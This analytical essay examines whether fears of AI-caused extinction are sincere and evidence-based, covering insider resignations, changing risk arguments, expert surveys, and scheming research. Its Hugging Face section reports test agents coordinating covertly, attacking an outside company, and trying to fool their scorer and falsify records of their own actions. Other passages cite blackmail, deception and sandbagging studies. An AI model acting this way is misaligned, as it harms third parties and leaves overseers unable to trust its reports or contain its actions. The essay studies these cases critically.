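On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt.

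Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He did gain fame, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting and was considering a career in independent commentary.

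Evan Hubinger's response is harder to explain as salesmanship. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Claiming that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone might attract some investors, but admitting that its makers do not know how to prevent this seems a poor way to sell it.

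Torres replied that TESCREALists appeared to have coordinated the publicity for Coxon's resignation. Safety groups do organise publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described them recruiting content creators in Berkeley that April, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has announced video advertisements and "strategic influencer collaborations" on its website. Coordination could explain why so many people heard about the resignation, but not why Coxon resigned. On Torres's own account, the people promoting him would also be sincere.

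Other resignations vary a good deal as evidence:

- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.
- The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among earlier insiders who raised the alarm. Hinton was 75 when he left Google. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded an AI company of his own, so neither gave up the industry.
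- In October 2026 three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns or working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). If OpenAI did punish them for speaking up, that would be odd behaviour for a company that profits from alarm.

Thousands of employees have stayed. Some may need the pay, and others may think the danger is small, so we can't tell from the resignations how common the fear is. But people like Kokotajlo do show that some of it is sincere. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that he thinks the chief executives are sincere too. His institute wants to stop their work, so he has little reason to flatter them. Gebru's explanation still fits much of the companies'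 lobbying, but it doesn't explain why people in general warn about AI.

### How the arguments changed

Sincere people can still protect a belief by finding new reasons for it. Gebru came close to this charge when she told Duran that these men write a letter every few years, giving 2015 and 2023 as examples. She called the latest warnings the "same old, same old" with more money. But she was complaining that the message stays the same, and she did not say which arguments had failed or what had replaced them. The two letters also asked for different things, in 2015 for research on making AI beneficial and in 2023 for a pause.

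The best statement of the charge comes from inside the safety community. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, identified at least six serious arguments for the field, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. He warned that when a field's conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, motivated reasoning may be at work. A commenter on the post suggested that people might have misread the early writers, or that the emphasis might have shifted. But if the early writers had changed their minds, or newcomers had joined because of the old arguments and then rejected them, the commenter thought this would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

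Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, like Turing before him, warned in a 1960 essay that machines might come to dominate people. The modern sequence of arguments starts with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In its main scenario, an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at improving itself, and it soon surpasses everyone. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* explains that the argument relies heavily on this sudden jump. The jump lets a single system gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world, and leaves people no chance to correct a badly chosen goal by trial and error.

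By 2019 people were making other arguments besides that one. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, reported that the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still thought that AI with the wrong goals could take control of the future from us. Others worried about misuse, or that AI could make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski wanted people who prioritised AI to say which argument actually persuaded them.

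In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described another danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour, but they cannot directly check what goal it has acquired. If it has acquired the wrong goal and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to behave as the developers want, because otherwise they would change it. It no longer has that reason once they release it.

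In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the latest version of the argument, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on our work, taxes and consent. If AI replaces human workers, officials and even creators of culture, institutions will have less reason to look after us, and we may gradually lose the power to change them. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a scheming machine. Christiano had described a slow loss of control in 2019, so the paper extended an existing argument more than it replaced one.

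### Refinement or motivated reasoning

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people became less confident when they dropped an argument. Suppose someone thinks a sudden jump in AI capabilities is 50% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with a jump and 10% without one. (These numbers are invented.) Their overall estimate is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%.

If they later decide that a jump is only 10% likely, the estimate should fall to

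0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%.

To stay at 35%, they would have to put the risk without a jump at about 32% instead of 10%, and we could fairly ask what they had learned to justify the increase.

People who rejected the sudden jump tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Bostrom's book presented catastrophe as the likely default. In 2019 the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected gradual progress, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would turn out safe without extra work by people like him. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy made a case for concern in 2021 that did not depend on a jump, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He raised this to over 10% the next year. But these are mostly different people, so the estimates are not evidence that individuals became less worried as their arguments failed.

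Yudkowsky is the critics' best example. He had expected researchers to design a self-improving AI deliberately. Instead, companies trained enormous neural networks that nobody fully understands, and he became more pessimistic. He has a reason, since it is harder to give a system the right goals if you can't tell what goals it has. But someone who becomes more worried whether or not AI develops as he expected should say in advance what would reassure him.

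Predictions made in advance have had mixed results. Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive behaviour in training before any AI system was capable of it, so later experiments could test the idea. The sudden jump Bostrom described has not happened so far, as AI has overtaken people at one task after another over several years. Defenders of his argument can say that the crucial threshold still lies ahead, and Coxon's warning about "self-improving superintelligence" shows that people never stopped making the older argument. Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because its early stages would look much like ordinary automation.

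Matthew Barnett, who had written about the subject for years, argued in 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values counted against the claim by early writers on AI risk that those values would be hard to specify for a machine. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what we want, and that the hard part was making it care. Bostrom's book supports him, since Bostrom writes there that an AI may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue a different goal. Still, if the early arguments led many readers to expect a machine that took instructions too literally, GPT-4 should have made those readers less worried.

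People have changed their minds in both directions. Torres left the movement. Barnett became more optimistic and in 2025 co-founded a company that aims to automate all work. Karnofsky published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and declined to recommend donating to it, but he later made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. Critics could attribute his change to the influence of the people around him, but that would not explain Barnett's.

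Others rejected old arguments without leaving the field. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, argued that the classic case depended too heavily on a "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it. He still wanted more work on AI risk. That could be a sensible response to uncertainty, or a sign that the conclusion didn't depend on the arguments. His criticism did at least reach a large audience of effective altruists, through a podcast run by one of their own organisations.

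## What surveys, experiments and the behaviour of AI systems show

Most AI researchers are not effective altruists. If that ideology produces the fear of extinction, most researchers who don't hold it should not have that fear. Several surveys provide a rough test of this.

### Who thinks AI could kill everyone

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The 1,321 who were asked and answered one version of a question about how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so some of them must have given much higher numbers. AI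 Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 answers were still the standard comparison in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported putting the same question to 241 AI models. The models' answers add little, since the models were trained on what people have written about AI.

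Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were asked from the doomers' perspective. Asking about extinction may itself lead respondents to think it deserves a probability. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who fear AI might have been keener to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience, the average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

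Grace answers the objection about self-selection well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, about 7% of everyone invited would still put the risk at 5% or more.

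So the concern is not confined to people tied to the TESCREAL bundle, although strong concern is much more common among them. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the safety community gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have adopted an ideology about it, but they are also unlikely to have studied the arguments. The reply to the charge of bias therefore also makes the 5% estimate weaker evidence about AI.

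O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often, and 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the answers analysed came from only about 4.3% of those invited. The survey also put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, at 4%, so up to 7% of respondents may have meant something like the doomers' fear.

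These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey. Few AI researchers worry most about extinction, but many will not rule it out when asked. Similarly, a homeowner can think there is a 5% chance that the house will burn down and still worry most about the mortgage.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to find out why they disagree about "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field found two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises as those who see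 AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

Field's result could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn them, or that people who are already afraid seek out the vocabulary, much as believers tend to know more theology than atheists do. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to argue about the risk. It chose them because they disagreed so strongly. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side had changed its view much by the end, when the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from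 AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

After weeks of argument, the two estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. If the worried group had evidence that would convince any open-minded person, we might have expected the sceptics to move further. The sceptics had heard the arguments, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their doubts, though it might explain those of some experts in Field's survey. The groups disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, so part of the dispute was about how soon it might happen.

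The institute's researchers later published the exercise in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025). The institute now also runs a monthly panel, but the spring 2026 results, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute), concern the pace of AI and its effects on society. The sceptics gave their 0.12% within weeks of GPT-4's release, so we don't know what they would think of the systems of 2026.

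### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various risks. The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

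Hoes had no obvious wish to support AI-doom arguments, and she announced the result by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but complains about that phrase. The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants answered soon after reading a few headlines.

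It also leaves open whether institutions are distracted. Someone can worry about two things at once, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, give examples of influence on funding and lawmakers. They say that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy over the next two years.

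That is evidence of access, but to show diversion we would also need to know what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy might have spent the $336 million on malaria or pandemics, and an adviser who fears extinction may also support rules against discrimination. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the effective altruists' own forum, concludes that the diversion probably has not happened. A more convincing test would track the grants and committee time given to AI's present harms before and after extinction became a political subject in 2023, and compare them with those given to the harms of a technology that nobody expects to cause extinction.

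### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The behaviour of AI systems is more direct evidence about the danger than surveys and headline experiments, which are about people. The best-documented case comes from July 2026.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) on hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

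Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not do honestly. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the required data. But they wrote that the scorer would check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and falsify the records of their own actions. Some gave up their chance of passing to collect information for the rest. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have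 just handed in the data.

Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and at least one refused to take part. They mostly aimed their deception at the scorer. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a progress report covering June 2026, METR (2026) had described agents that routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

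The incident supports one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Doomers have long said that a capable AI would seek access, information and help in pursuit of almost any goal, and hide its actions from anything that might stop it. The agents at OpenAI did a version of this for a test score. But METR found no sign of a plan to take power, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI deactivated the main model. For such behaviour to end in extinction, AI systems would have to pursue a goal that was deadly to humans and defeat people's efforts to stop them.

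Critics can fairly blame OpenAI. Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue" as an answer to the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The company set impossible tasks, which METR agrees encouraged cheating, and switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of the hacking. But accidents caused by negligence still do harm. Human negligence is part of most accidents, and the safety community's fear is largely that companies will be negligent with something much more powerful.

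METR's account warrants caution. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, agreed the list of questions and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for free. It could not run the main model again, and it relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, though that model had taken part in the attack. Several commenters on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought the inquiry much too narrow, and one said nobody should call it independent. One of the METR investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had worked at Open Philanthropy. None of this casts much doubt on the attack itself, since OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of it.

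### Whether researchers read too much into AI behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, urges caution in interpreting such behaviour. The researchers examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers do not want. The studies reminded them of attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Psychologists were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to converse with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded Nim's sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

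Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. In one well-known account, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In another study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions because the experimenters had told it to, as an obedient model would. Other researchers wrote scenarios that pushed a model towards blackmail and closed off its alternatives. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to words such as "pretending", which imply beliefs and intentions that a system able to play any role may not have.

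Summerfield and colleagues noted that most of these papers came from a "tight-knit community" that expects AGI soon, and warned of groupthink. Their criticism resembles Gebru and Torres's, but they proposed ways for researchers to address it: counting how often the behaviour occurs, adding a control condition, and stating in advance what would count as scheming. They said they wanted better experiments because they took existential risk seriously.

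A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments accepted much of this. The researcher agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires controls, but said that stress tests have a different purpose. If a company claims that its model always follows the rules, one contrived case of blackmail refutes the claim. The researcher did not accept the objection to words like "pretending", arguing that even if a model is only playing a character, people deal with that character every day, so its apparent aims matter. That seems right for predicting what a system will do, but it leaves open whether the aims would persist if the model played a different role.

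Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases that nobody had staged. For *Scheming in the wild*, they searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as systems ignoring direct instructions, getting around safeguards or lying to users. None was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though wider use of agents could. Because people tend to post alarming cases, the study cannot measure how common such incidents are.

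The objection applies less to the Hugging Face incident than to most experiments. Nobody staged the attack, and of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before it began, more than 90% joined in. That is hard to dismiss as a chosen anecdote. The explanation of the agents' motives is less certain, because it depends on their written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual motives. METR also had no control group. If it could have given the same model only solvable tasks, we would know more about whether the model attacks other companies when it has no need to cheat.

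### Whether the systems are capable enough

The warnings also assume that AI can become very powerful, and the critics were still ridiculing that assumption in autumn 2026. In September, Bender and colleagues promoted a podcast episode that mocks claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". In November, Gebru told Duran that she felt as if she were in a "zombie apocalypse", where the zombie was the story of godlike AI. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, described AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings".

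An AI that could outplan the people trying to stop it would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. The critics' premise therefore depends on what AI systems can do, and the record from late 2026 counts against the strong version of that premise.

In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it says that every zero of the function, apart from some well-understood ones, has the form

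s = ½ + it,

where t is a real number. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for more than 160 years. No AI could have copied the proof from its training data, because there was no proof to copy. A "stochastic parrot" was a useful image in 2021 for a program that produced fluent nonsense, but it would have led few people to expect this.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right, since producing a mathematical proof does not demonstrate general intelligence and developers have done more than scale up the old methods. But anyone who now dismisses the capabilities as hype has to explain results like that proof.

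The critics' claim that AI systems are unreliable is better supported. While METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack, one of its AI analysis agents invented differences between two sets of records, and another missed a large amount of data. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. The model behind these agents had also helped to attack a real company, so a system can be unreliable and still do serious damage. The argument that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose matters more as the system grows more capable.

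Success in mathematics does not prove that AI could take over the world. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems with clear right answers. They cannot give it the same practice at overthrowing governments, which would also resist. A critic could accept the Riemann proof and still think extinction very unlikely, but the case would then have to rest on evidence about security, politics and the physical world more than on how language models produce sentences.

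### Long-term risk without superintelligence

AlgorithmWatch takes a position between the two camps. Loi and colleagues take the long-term risks of increasingly powerful models seriously, but they reject arguments that treat superintelligence as inevitable. If everyone assumes it is coming, they say, governments stop asking whether companies should build it and ask only how to align it with human values.

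They also object to the "false precision" of multiplying experts' guesses by countless future generations. The gap between the forecasters' estimates of 20% and 0.12% supports this objection. Loi and colleagues suggest a different route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against threats to our survival. They suspect that longtermists neglect such routes because they are harder to model, but admit that showing this would take research.

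They propose assessing how AI systems affect people's rights and holding companies accountable for the systems they already have. Such accountability would have been useful in July. A regulator does not need to believe in superintelligence to insist that a company isolate its hacking agents properly, or to send in investigators whose questions the company cannot limit.

The position is weaker when applied to a disaster that would leave no second chance. Accountability usually works by finding out who caused a harm and penalising them or making them change, which is no help after extinction. Loi and colleagues also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but to decide how strong and expensive those should be, governments would still need at least a rough idea of how likely the worst outcome is.
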